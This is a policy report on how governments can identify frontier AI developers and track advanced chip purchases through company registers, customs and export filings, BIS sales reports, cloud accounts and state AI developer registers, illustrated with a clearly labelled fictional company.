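# Tracking AI Developers and Compute Purchases Through Registries and Transaction Records

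## What does a government need to know, and why do its records not fit together?

Governments that want to oversee advanced AI need to identify the companies that build it and track the computing hardware those companies depend on. They have to work mostly from company registers, customs filings, reports of chip sales, and the customer accounts of cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Agencies and companies keep most of these records for other purposes, such as collecting duties or billing customers, and some governments lack even basic records. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks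 US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

In November, the United States began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and several other countries. Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*. In July 2025 the trade ministry, MITI (2025), had announced a permit requirement for high-performance AI chips of US origin, but it covers only exports, transhipments and transits, so the permit files have no record of chips that enter Malaysia and stay there.

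### Developing, owning and using

A government may want to know who develops advanced models, who owns the chips, or who uses the chips. These are usually different organisations, though people often confuse them and a few very large companies do all three. A developer can train a model entirely on rented chips. A data centre company can own thousands of chips without ever having trained a model, and its customers may be banks or universities that neither develop advanced models nor own the chips they use.

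The case behind much of the recent pressure on Malaysia shows how much the answers can differ. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026), the Singapore company Megaspeed International bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. The chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary is called Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, and Johari said his ministry had received no evidence that it broke Malaysian law. An official who had only the sales records would see the name Megaspeed, and would need to know to search for Speedmatrix in the Malaysian company register. Neither source would identify the customers running programs on the chips, which was the point in dispute.

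The chips' location is another question. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025 Singapore's government could establish that servers which might contain Nvidia chips had gone on to Malaysia, but not where they ended up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats checking location as a separate problem from checking end users and end uses. It counts as "end users" both those who acquire chips and those who only have access to them. That is reasonable for export enforcement, but for anyone working from records it helps to keep the two groups apart, because a sales report has information about the chips' owner and a cloud account has information about their user.

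What a government needs to know depends on its purpose. A safety regulator mainly needs to know who the developer is, since it can hold a company to a reporting duty only if it knows the company exists. The legislature gives its reasons in the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*: not all developers disclose consistent and sufficient information, and the state needs timely incident reports to notice when dangerous capabilities emerge. An official planning electricity supply needs to know where the chips are and how much power they draw, but hardly needs to know whose model is running. Malaysia's planned disclosure duty for data centres, which would cover chip imports and power use, would help with both electricity planning and enforcement.

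Export controls used to depend mostly on who bought the chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent capacity in data centres abroad, which the American rule of November 2026 aims to prevent. With the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, also gave its interpretation of an older restriction on chips "for" companies from China and other restricted countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS said the restriction had always applied if such a company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's compute. So exporters, and any agency checking on them, now have to establish both who is buying the chips and who is remotely using most of the data centre's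 compute.

An international agreement on AI would require the most information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides checking compliance into two parts, confirming that states' declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, for example in hidden data centres. Sales and ownership records could help most with the second part. If a seller reports a batch of chips that no data centre has declared, there is reason to look for them.

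### Measuring compute

Compute means either the hardware that trains and runs AI models or the amount of calculation that hardware performs. Laws measure the two in different units, and confusing the units leads to wrong conclusions about what a purchase shows.

The amount of calculation used to train a model is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. New York's RAISE Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train such a model.

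Hardware capacity is measured in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export controls. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. According to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), under rules that BIS announced in October 2023 and that largely took effect that November, a TPP of 4,800 alone puts a chip in the strictest category of control. Less powerful chips also qualify if their performance is high enough relative to their area. The TPP of multiple chips can be added together. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies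 from restricted countries. That is about 750 H100 chips, according to an estimate that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch.

Converting TPP to FLOP requires knowing how long the chips ran and how close to peak speed, and no sales record contains either fact. Running at peak speed on 16-bit numbers, those 750 chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of them would need under twelve days at peak speed, but perhaps a month in practice, because real training runs fall well short of it. A purchase record can therefore show that a buyer could train a frontier model within some period, but not that it did. A company can also pass the export threshold while remaining far below the developer threshold.

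### From the chip designer to the customer

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture and package them. Avellar and Grunewald write that some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, which install the chips in complete machines, and others buy through distributors and resellers. There are only a few major distributors, and they typically sell to resellers. There are many resellers, most of them small and spread around the world.

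The eventual owner puts the servers in a data centre, which may belong to another company. A data centre operator may use the machines for its own work, or a cloud provider may rent them out by the hour or the year. The customer who signs the cloud contract may resell the capacity or train a model for somebody else. The November 2026 rule applies to these arrangements too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to look past the direct customer, and lists an opaque reseller or broker as one thing that can trigger the licence requirement.

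Each time a chip changes hands, the handover produces a record, but that record usually covers only one step. A server builder knows its distributor, for example, and a reseller knows its buyer. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the full paper trail of every chip would not be feasible, because it crosses several jurisdictions and many intermediaries. Information is also worst where governments most want it, at the bottom of the chain, where resellers and renters are numerous and sometimes short-lived. The handful of large companies at the top keep good records.

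### Legal entities and corporate groups

In everyday speech, a "company" is usually a corporate group, which may contain hundreds of legal entities tied together by ownership or control. A legal entity is a single registered company or other body that can own property and sign contracts. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the group, while a beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company. Groups create separate entities for ordinary reasons such as tax, liability and local law, so an unfamiliar subsidiary name is not in itself suspicious.

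Company registries issue numbers to individual legal entities within one country, and none issues a number to a group. But the rules on AI and chips increasingly depend on groups. New York applies its heaviest duties to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. New York also defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so a developer in the legal sense need not be a single entity. US export rules include a test of where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and the same test appears in guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May. An agency applying any of these rules has to work out for itself who belongs to the group, using records about the individual members.

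### Five records of one company

An invented example makes the difficulty easier to see. Quillmere is a fictional AI company, and so are all its subsidiaries, names and numbers. Quillmere Holdings, Inc., an American company with group revenue of $900 million a year, is the ultimate parent of three others:

- Quillmere Labs, Inc. develops the models and trades as Quillmere AI.
- QML Compute Sdn. Bhd., a Malaysian private company, owns 2,000 H100 chips (about 32 million TPP) in a data centre in Johor, where they answer users' queries.
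- Northlight Research LLC rents 20,000 H100 chips from an American cloud provider for five months, and Quillmere Labs trains its newest model on them.

At 40% of peak speed, the rented chips perform slightly more than 10^26 operations in that time. This makes Quillmere Labs a large frontier developer under New York law, even though the group does not own the chips.

| Record | What identifies the party | What is missing | Quillmere's entry (invented) |
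|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | Registered name, company number, address, directors | Chips and models; often the ultimate parent | QML Compute Sdn. Bhd., company no. Q-0417 |
| Customs filing (US export) | Names and addresses of exporter and foreign recipient; a transaction number for the filing | The recipient's company number, as a rule; any later resale | Q.M.L. Computing, at a warehouse address in Johor |
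| Chip sales report (to BIS) | Names of the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users | Company numbers and chip serial numbers | Quillmere Compute Malaysia; parent "Quillmere Group" |
| Cloud account | Account number, contract name, billing details, results of any know-your-customer (KYC) checks | The customer's own customers, unless the provider asks | Account 7730-2218, Northlight Research LLC |
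| AI developer register (New York) | All business names, addresses, larger owners, three contacts | Company number; chips; sister companies | Quillmere Labs, Inc., trading as Quillmere AI |

Exporters must file the new chip sales report monthly when they rely on an exemption for recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is American and who are in one of the five countries the rule singles out (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the report's contents, which also include the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The developer register comes from a provision that takes effect on 1 January 2027, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The state office that runs the register may ask for information the statute doesn't list, so it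 could add a company number.

A search for "Quillmere" finds only two of the five records, even though nobody at Quillmere has hidden anything. An analyst has to decide whether Q.M.L. Computing, listed at a warehouse, is the same company as QML Compute, listed at its registered office. Only the sales report connects the Malaysian subsidiary to the top of the group, but it uses the name "Quillmere Group", which belongs to no registered company. New York's list of owners links Quillmere Labs to Quillmere Holdings above it but not to Northlight alongside it, so the cloud account, the only record of where the frontier model was trained, shares no name, number or address with the other four.

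The quantities don't match either. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the US government's licence and export records show cumulative shipments, not what a facility holds today. If QML Compute sold 500 of its chips next year, the customs total would still be 2,000.

No single official can see all five. BIS, the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection have access to American export filings, which are otherwise confidential. New York will publish its list of registered developers. Cloud providers hold their customers' account records. A Malaysian official can look up QML Compute's directors and address in the national company register, but nothing about its chips. The American export filings probably contain some of what Johari asked Washington for, but not all of it, because a server shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to Johor never leaves an American port and so generates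 no filing.

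## Can AI developers be found by requiring them to register?

Of the five records that mention Quillmere, New York's register is the only one whose purpose is to identify AI developers. A legislature sets a test, any company that meets it has to file its details with a government office, and the office can penalise those that fail to file. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares this with ordinary company registration, where a company has to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf. Without a named agent, a government may have trouble starting a lawsuit against the company.

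### New York's register

Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. The register is run by the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body within New York's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. DIGIT is still very small. The governor announced its first full-time hire only in September, according to radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

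"Large" frontier developers must register if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in New York. A developer is "large" if it exceeds both 10^26 operations and $500 million in group revenue. Companies headquartered elsewhere are not exempt, the National Law Review notes. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (Public.Law, 2026) exempts New York universities doing academic research and Empire AI, a state research consortium.

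The duty can begin months before a model is finished, because the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) covers any company that has started training and intends to pass the compute threshold. This is useful for early warning, but it depends on the company's plans, which outsiders can't see.

The revenue test leaves a large gap. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells almost nothing does not count as a large frontier developer, however much compute it uses. It would still have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a transparency report when it releases a model. But if it kept the model for internal use and had no incidents, New York might never receive a document naming it. This gap may well matter more than deliberate evasion, since companies can use it legally.

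A company's disclosure statement must list its larger owners, along with names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must list only owners of 50% or more. That would reveal a parent company, but the list would be empty for a listed company with scattered shareholders. The statute doesn't make clear which rule applies to a private subsidiary of a listed company. It also allows "entities" as owners, so the list may include an investment fund without naming the people behind it.

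The statute doesn't require a company number, a tax number or a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), the 20-character code that financial regulators use to identify companies. It also doesn't require the names of the developer's models, their training compute or the group's revenue, although compute and revenue determine whether the company has to register. DIGIT could add these to its form, and the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) also allows it to consider further reporting requirements.

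A registered company must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported details change materially. It also sends DIGIT a confidential summary, normally every quarter, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* allows DIGIT to share these summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. The summaries could help show whether a registered developer is still active, which a two-year-old disclosure statement can't.

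The penalties for staying off the register look weak. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year of fines would total $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company required to register. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) doesn't mention registration by name. It does include failing to "transmit a compliant document", which may or may not cover the disclosure statement. The Paypers reports that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

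The drafting could also cause trouble. The clause on daily fines applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", but that term isn't in the definitions. A company contesting a fine would presumably cite the omission.

Registered developers share the cost of running the scheme, so a company has a small reason not to register. Once registered, it has a reason to tell DIGIT about competitors who haven't.

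### Other American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds but creates no register. Large developers send risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and all frontier developers must report serious incidents to it, so the office will gradually build a partial list of the companies that comply. The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, but doesn't have to say who owns the company.

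Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is closer to New York's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, listing their identity, addresses, owners and contacts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the law. The law firm Akerman contrasts this with California and New York, which don't yet have a clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety frameworks. The audits won't help much in finding developers, though, because a company won't hire an auditor until it accepts that the law covers it.

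The United States came closest to a national reporting system in September 2024, when BIS proposed a rule covering both large models and large computing clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the Commerce Department to collect this information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over industry for national defence. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections between its machines, would also have had to report. A cluster of that speed needs roughly 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision.

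Requiring reports on clusters as well as models would have let BIS check one company's report against another's. If a cluster's owner reported it and no developer reported a training run there, BIS could have asked who was using it. The check would have been incomplete because clusters below the threshold didn't have to be reported. Quillmere's 20,000 rented chips have only a fifth of the threshold capacity, so their owner would have had to report them only if they were part of a cluster that met the threshold. Quillmere Labs would still have had to report its training run.

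President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, as Latham & Watkins note. A voluntary process may produce detailed information about the developers who take part, but it can't show that there are no others.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that level, or of learning that it will. Quillmere's model would pass it about 15 days into its five-month training run. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, but it must still notify the Commission. These duties apply to models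 placed on the EU market, so a model that a foreign company uses only internally may fall outside them.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. It can consider facts that are easier to see from outside, such as how many businesses use the model. Unlike officials in New York, European officials don't have to prove that a model passed the compute threshold before they act. The possible fines are also far larger, at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

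China's registration requirement depends instead on whether a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Since March 2022, companies offering such services have had to file their recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Within ten working days of launch, they must submit details including the provider's name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Rules from August 2023 extended the filing duty to generative AI services offered to the public and added a security assessment. The administration counted 302 registered generative services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year.

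The number of Chinese filings is a poor estimate of the number of frontier developers. Many registered services need only modest compute, and several may come from one company. The generative AI rules also don't require a company to file a very large model that it trains but doesn't offer to the public in China. The filings do show which company takes responsibility for a public service, which is probably what a regulator concerned mainly with content most wants to know.

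| Scheme | Who must come forward | What they provide | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in group revenue | Names, addresses, larger owners, contacts | By 1 January 2027; then every two years or after material changes |
| Illinois | Developers above the same thresholds | Identity, addresses, owners, contacts | Every year from 2027 |
| California | No register | Public transparency reports; risk summaries and incident reports to the state | At release, quarterly, and after incidents |
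| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Notification for each model | Within two weeks |
| China | Providers of public services that could shape opinion | Provider, service, algorithm type, self-assessment; security assessment for generative AI | Around launch |
| US federal proposal of 2024 (not in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of very large clusters | Notification, then answers to BIS's questions | Every quarter |

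### Should governments register models?

McKernon and colleagues propose a national register of models, with the developer's details as one part of each entry. They argue that the register would let a government monitor what frontier models can do and identify which models a rule applies to. They say it would also give officials a basis for writing new rules and help them build technical knowledge. The point about enforcement seems the most persuasive, because a rule about models is hard to apply if nobody in government has a list of them.

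The proposal would also collect information that New York doesn't, including each model's size, its training compute and general details of the hardware used to develop it. The hardware and compute fields would help anyone trying to connect developers with chips. If Quillmere Labs declared that it had trained a model on about 20,000 H100s, an official could ask who owned or rented them and look for Northlight. With only a list of owners and addresses, the official would have no reason to ask.

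Registration takes developers some work, but for companies above New York's revenue threshold, filling in a short form is trivial. McKernon and colleagues would limit the work by collecting mostly information that developers already have, requiring no licence and asking for only two updates a year. The burden would be greater if governments lowered the threshold enough to include small companies, or if each state required the same facts in a different format. Latham & Watkins expect compliance programmes built for California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit.

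Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A competitor could learn a lot from a model's architecture, training data and compute. McKernon and colleagues want the register to be "pragmatically confidential and secure", and governments do keep other commercial information confidential, including export filings. But the most useful fields for matching records are also among the most sensitive. A government could publish the list of developers and keep the technical details private, though this would make it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes.

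Fixed thresholds also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so models that a legislature meant to cover fall below the threshold. Cheaper computing brings more companies above it, including some well behind the frontier. McKernon and colleagues suggested setting the threshold above the models already in use in 2024 but low enough to catch the next generation. That makes sense for an initial threshold, but it has to be updated regularly. The European Commission can amend its threshold without passing a new law. California's Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

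### Facts that the developer holds

All these duties depend heavily on what developers disclose about themselves. McKernon and colleagues compare AI with the EU's chemicals regulation, which requires registration above one tonne a year, and with the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, where inspectors confirm what registered organisations have disclosed. Training compute is harder to check than a stock of chemicals because it is calculated from internal logs, and the American state registers have no inspectors to read those logs.

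Outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold. If the true token count were 10% lower, the model would fall below it. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the parameters in use count in the formula. Many developers publish none of these figures. The formula also leaves out most of the compute in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. The state laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, so an outsider could estimate the original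 training run correctly and still greatly underestimate the total.

Even complete records of the hardware might not show whether a company is a frontier developer. The estimate that put Northlight's rented chips just over 10^26 operations assumed that they ran at 40% of peak speed. At 35%, they would perform about 0.90 × 10^26, and Quillmere Labs wouldn't be a frontier developer. An official would need the developer's logs to know which figure was right, and would also have to confirm that the chips had worked on a single model.

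Revenue is easier to check, but only when a group publishes its accounts, as listed groups do. Private American groups usually don't, so an official applying New York's test to Quillmere from outside would have to add up the revenue of every affiliate, excluding sales between affiliates.

It is also not entirely clear what compute developers should count. If a company modifies a model that someone else trained, it is arguable under New York's wording whether the company must count the compute used to train the original. If it must, the company may not know its total.

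California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review whether people other than the developer can verify who the law covers, whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered, and how simple the test is. These aims can conflict. A test based on a model's capabilities or number of users might be easier to verify from outside, but a company couldn't apply it reliably before training began.

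### Finding a developer that has not registered

For now, the best-known frontier developers are easy to find without a register. The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have to register in New York, and officials already know about both. For such companies, the register is useful for identifying the responsible legal entity, its owners and a contact person. It is harder to find companies that use their models only internally, foreign developers with a small presence in the state, and subsidiaries of groups better known for something else.

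DIGIT could check its register against other governments' lists with little effort. The Illinois filings, for example, have the same thresholds. If a developer appeared on only one list, DIGIT could at least write to ask why, though there might be a good explanation, such as the developer having no connection with one of the states. European notifications could give early warning, because a model passes the European threshold of 10^25 operations well before it reaches 10^26. Both checks depend on agencies sharing the filings or publishing enough of them, and on someone matching the names.

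Public announcements can also help identify developers. A developer that releases a model usually wants customers to know about it, and may publish test results or technical details that suggest how much compute it used. McKernon and colleagues would also require businesses to check that a model is registered before they use it. An unregistered developer would then risk losing sales, which might worry it more than New York's daily fine. Customers could do a similar check using New York's published list, although the RAISE Act doesn't require them to. Neither announcements nor customer checks would reveal a model that a company only uses internally.

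Investment records can help find AI companies that have little revenue. American companies that raise money privately often file a notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives the company's legal name and the amount raised. If an AI company raises a very large sum, that is a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't show that the company spent the money on training. Planning applications and requests for power connections can reveal large data centres, but they are often filed under the name of a property company or a subsidiary created for one site.

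Employees have better information than any of these records provide. Illinois protects workers who report violations of its law only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who schedules training runs and knows the compute total may not qualify. New York lets the public report suspected safety incidents to DIGIT, but the statute doesn't extend this channel to failures to register.

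Cloud usage records could show who rented enough chips for a frontier training run. If a developer buys its own chips, the seller's records may be the best way to find it, but a chip sold and installed within the United States generates no export filing.

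## What do chip sales and customs records show about buyers?

Selling a chip across a border creates much more paperwork than selling it at home. Suppose the 2,000 H100 chips owned by QML Compute, Quillmere's Malaysian subsidiary, arrived in Johor in late November 2026 in 250 eight-chip servers. QML Compute ordered the servers from Pemberlin Trading, a reseller in Singapore. Pemberlin ordered them from Larkfell Systems, a server builder in California, which had them flown straight to Malaysia. Pemberlin and Larkfell, like Quillmere, are fictional.

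### The papers for one shipment

The shipment produces at least six kinds of document, and different people hold each of them.

| Document | Parties on it | Product and quantity | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | QML Compute and Pemberlin on one; Pemberlin and Larkfell on the other | Server model; 250 units | The buyer and seller on each order |
| Invoices | The same two pairs | Server model; 250 units; price | The buyer and seller, plus customs for the invoice used at the border |
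| US electronic export filing | Larkfell; its freight forwarder; "Q.M.L. Computing" as recipient | Tariff code, short description, quantity, value, export-control class | BIS, the Census Bureau, US Customs and Border Protection |
| Air waybill | Often just the forwarder and its Malaysian agent on the airline's copy | "Computer servers"; number of packages; weight | The airline, the forwarders, customs |
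| Malaysian import declaration | The importer and its customs agent | Tariff code, description, quantity, value | Malaysian customs |
| Warehouse receipt | The warehouse and its customer | Packages or servers, sometimes with serial numbers | The warehouse and its customer |

Some of these documents share a reference number. When the American system accepts an export filing, it issues an Internal Transaction Number, which the exporter gives to the carrier. The import declaration normally includes the waybill number. Someone with the export filing, the waybill and the import declaration could follow the servers from California to Johor without comparing company names. However, American agencies hold the export filing, and Malaysian customs holds the import declaration.

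Serial numbers appear mainly in private documents. The US export filing has a field for a used car's identification number but none for a server's serial number. It also gives the quantity in servers rather than chips, so an official who sees a shipment of 250 servers has to know the model to work out that it contains 2,000 chips.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor, the exporter or BIS could check a random sample of shipments. The checker would compare the parties, quantities and destinations in the order, invoice and export filing with the licence, then compare the licence with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's logs. They think language models could do much of the reading. BIS already has the legal authority to run these checks, but how systematically it does so is unclear. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because people can forge documents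 and hide behind complicated corporate structures. They expect the method on its own to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

### Searching for AI chips by tariff code

Customs authorities classify goods by tariff code, and nearly all trading countries share the first six digits. These codes are based on the type of object and mostly not on its computing speed. A complete AI server normally falls under 8471.50, the code for computer processing units, which also covers ordinary web servers. An H100 chip on a circuit board would probably fall under 8473.30, for computer parts, while a bare chip would fall under 8542.31, which covers many kinds of processors and controllers. A search for AI chips therefore has to cover at least three codes, each of which includes many other goods.

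This may be why Malaysia's trade minister says the government doesn't know who imports the chips, even though importers have to file declarations. The names are probably in the customs files, but officials have no simple way to find the right ones.

A government can create a separate code for AI servers by adding its own digits to the six-digit customs code that countries share, but importers would still have to classify their goods honestly. Officials could also search customs records for servers with a high value per kilogram. An eight-chip H100 server might cost $250,000 and weigh 130 kilograms, or about $1,900 per kilogram, while an ordinary server at $8,000 and 25 kilograms comes to $320 per kilogram. The search would also catch other expensive machines and would miss importers who understate the price, but it would give officials a much shorter list to investigate.

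American export-control classes separate AI chips from other goods far better than tariff codes do, because BIS defines the classes by performance. Class 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Exporters put the class in their American export filings, but Malaysia's import system is based on tariff codes.

### Forwarders, resellers and resale

In the American filing, exporters name the "ultimate consignee", the main party abroad that receives the goods. BIS's definition excludes freight forwarders, which only arrange transport. But whoever fills in the form may give the address where the lorry will unload, which is how "Q.M.L. Computing" got a warehouse address. BIS advises exporters to treat a forwarder listed as the final destination as a warning sign.

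A filing can correctly name a reseller as the consignee. The filer must classify the consignee as a direct consumer, a government body, a reseller, or other/unknown. If Pemberlin had bought the servers for stock, with no customer yet, the filing would have named Pemberlin and labelled it a reseller. An official could at least pick out such filings and ask the resellers who their buyers were.

Invoices can also be misleading about where chips are shipped. Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2025 because Nvidia sorted revenue by the customer's billing address. Nvidia reported that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. An estimate of the number of chips in the country based on the billing figures would have been about nine times too high.

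Once the servers are in Johor, QML Compute could sell some to a nearby company without filing a customs declaration, so the sale wouldn't appear in customs records. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what a reseller does later only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Under BIS's guidance, exporters have a duty to ask questions when there are warning signs, and they can't avoid that duty by keeping themselves ignorant. A foreign reseller is also liable under American law, but investigators may need its company records and its government's help to prove a violation.

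### The monthly reports under section 743.10

The American licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries took effect on 19 November 2026. It also covers transfers within each country, so QML Compute's sale across the road could now need a licence. The requirement applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) by saying that the five countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

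American buyers and their foreign subsidiaries, such as QML Compute, are exempt only if the supplier files the monthly sales reports set out in section 743.10 of the export regulations. The exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Singapore company that sends servers on to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia therefore has to report to Washington.

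The reports are due by the first business day of the following month. The first were due on 1 December and covered the last 12 days of November. Some shipments may be missing from them, because goods already on their way on 19 November could travel under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, as A&O Shearman note.

The National Law Review (2026) lists the fields. Larkfell's report on the Quillmere shipment might contain these entries:

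| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Transaction parties | Larkfell Systems; Pemberlin Trading; Quillmere Compute Malaysia |
| Their ultimate parents | For the buyer, "Quillmere Group" |
| Ultimate destination | Johor, Malaysia |
| Additional end users | None |
| Export-control class, to the paragraph | 4A090.a |
| Product name and stock code | Eight-chip H100 server, LK-8H |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 126,656 per server |
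| Quantity | 250 |
| Transaction date | 24 November 2026 |

The buyer's ultimate parent is probably the most useful field. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that a Singapore address is only a first step in establishing who a buyer is. Here the supplier has to do some of the remaining work, and it has a reason to do it properly because the exemption depends on the answer. It also has a reason to conclude that a buyer has an American parent when it doesn't.

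TPP matters because "quantity" could refer to single chips or whole racks. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives a TPP of 2,592,000 for a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, more than 160 times that of a single H100. Ten units could therefore total about 158,000 TPP if they are H100s, or about 26 million if they are these racks. BIS needs to specify whether suppliers should enter TPP per chip, per server or for the whole order. Larkfell's order comes to about 31.7 million TPP using the per-server figure of 126,656 above, but an analyst who mistook that figure for the total would think that QML Compute had bought only eight chips.

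The National Law Review's list doesn't include serial numbers, company registration numbers or Legal Entity Identifiers. BIS may ask for more than the law firms describe, because its summary at the front of the rule mentions only "certain reporting requirements" and Legal 500's list ends with "other required information". The stock code can't identify individual servers because every server of the same model has the same code. Without serial numbers, BIS could count the same 250 servers twice if Larkfell reports the export and Pemberlin then reports handing them over in Malaysia.

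The reports also can't show how many chips a country has. They omit chips installed before 19 November, and if QML Compute later moved its servers to Germany, the transfer would not produce a section 743.10 report that BIS could use to subtract them from the first country's total. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring companies to keep inventory records. BIS required such records, and reports twice a year, from data centres with a special pre-approved status, but the November rule abolished that status.

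Monthly reports on American buyers make sense even though the worry is diversion to China, because other buyers in the five countries generally need a licence, and a licence application can contain more detail than a sales report. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants who want to sell certain chips to China to list some of the people who will use them remotely. From the applications and reports together, BIS should learn about most lawful new shipments to the five countries. It will learn much less about shipments to Germany or Japan, where neither requirement normally applies.

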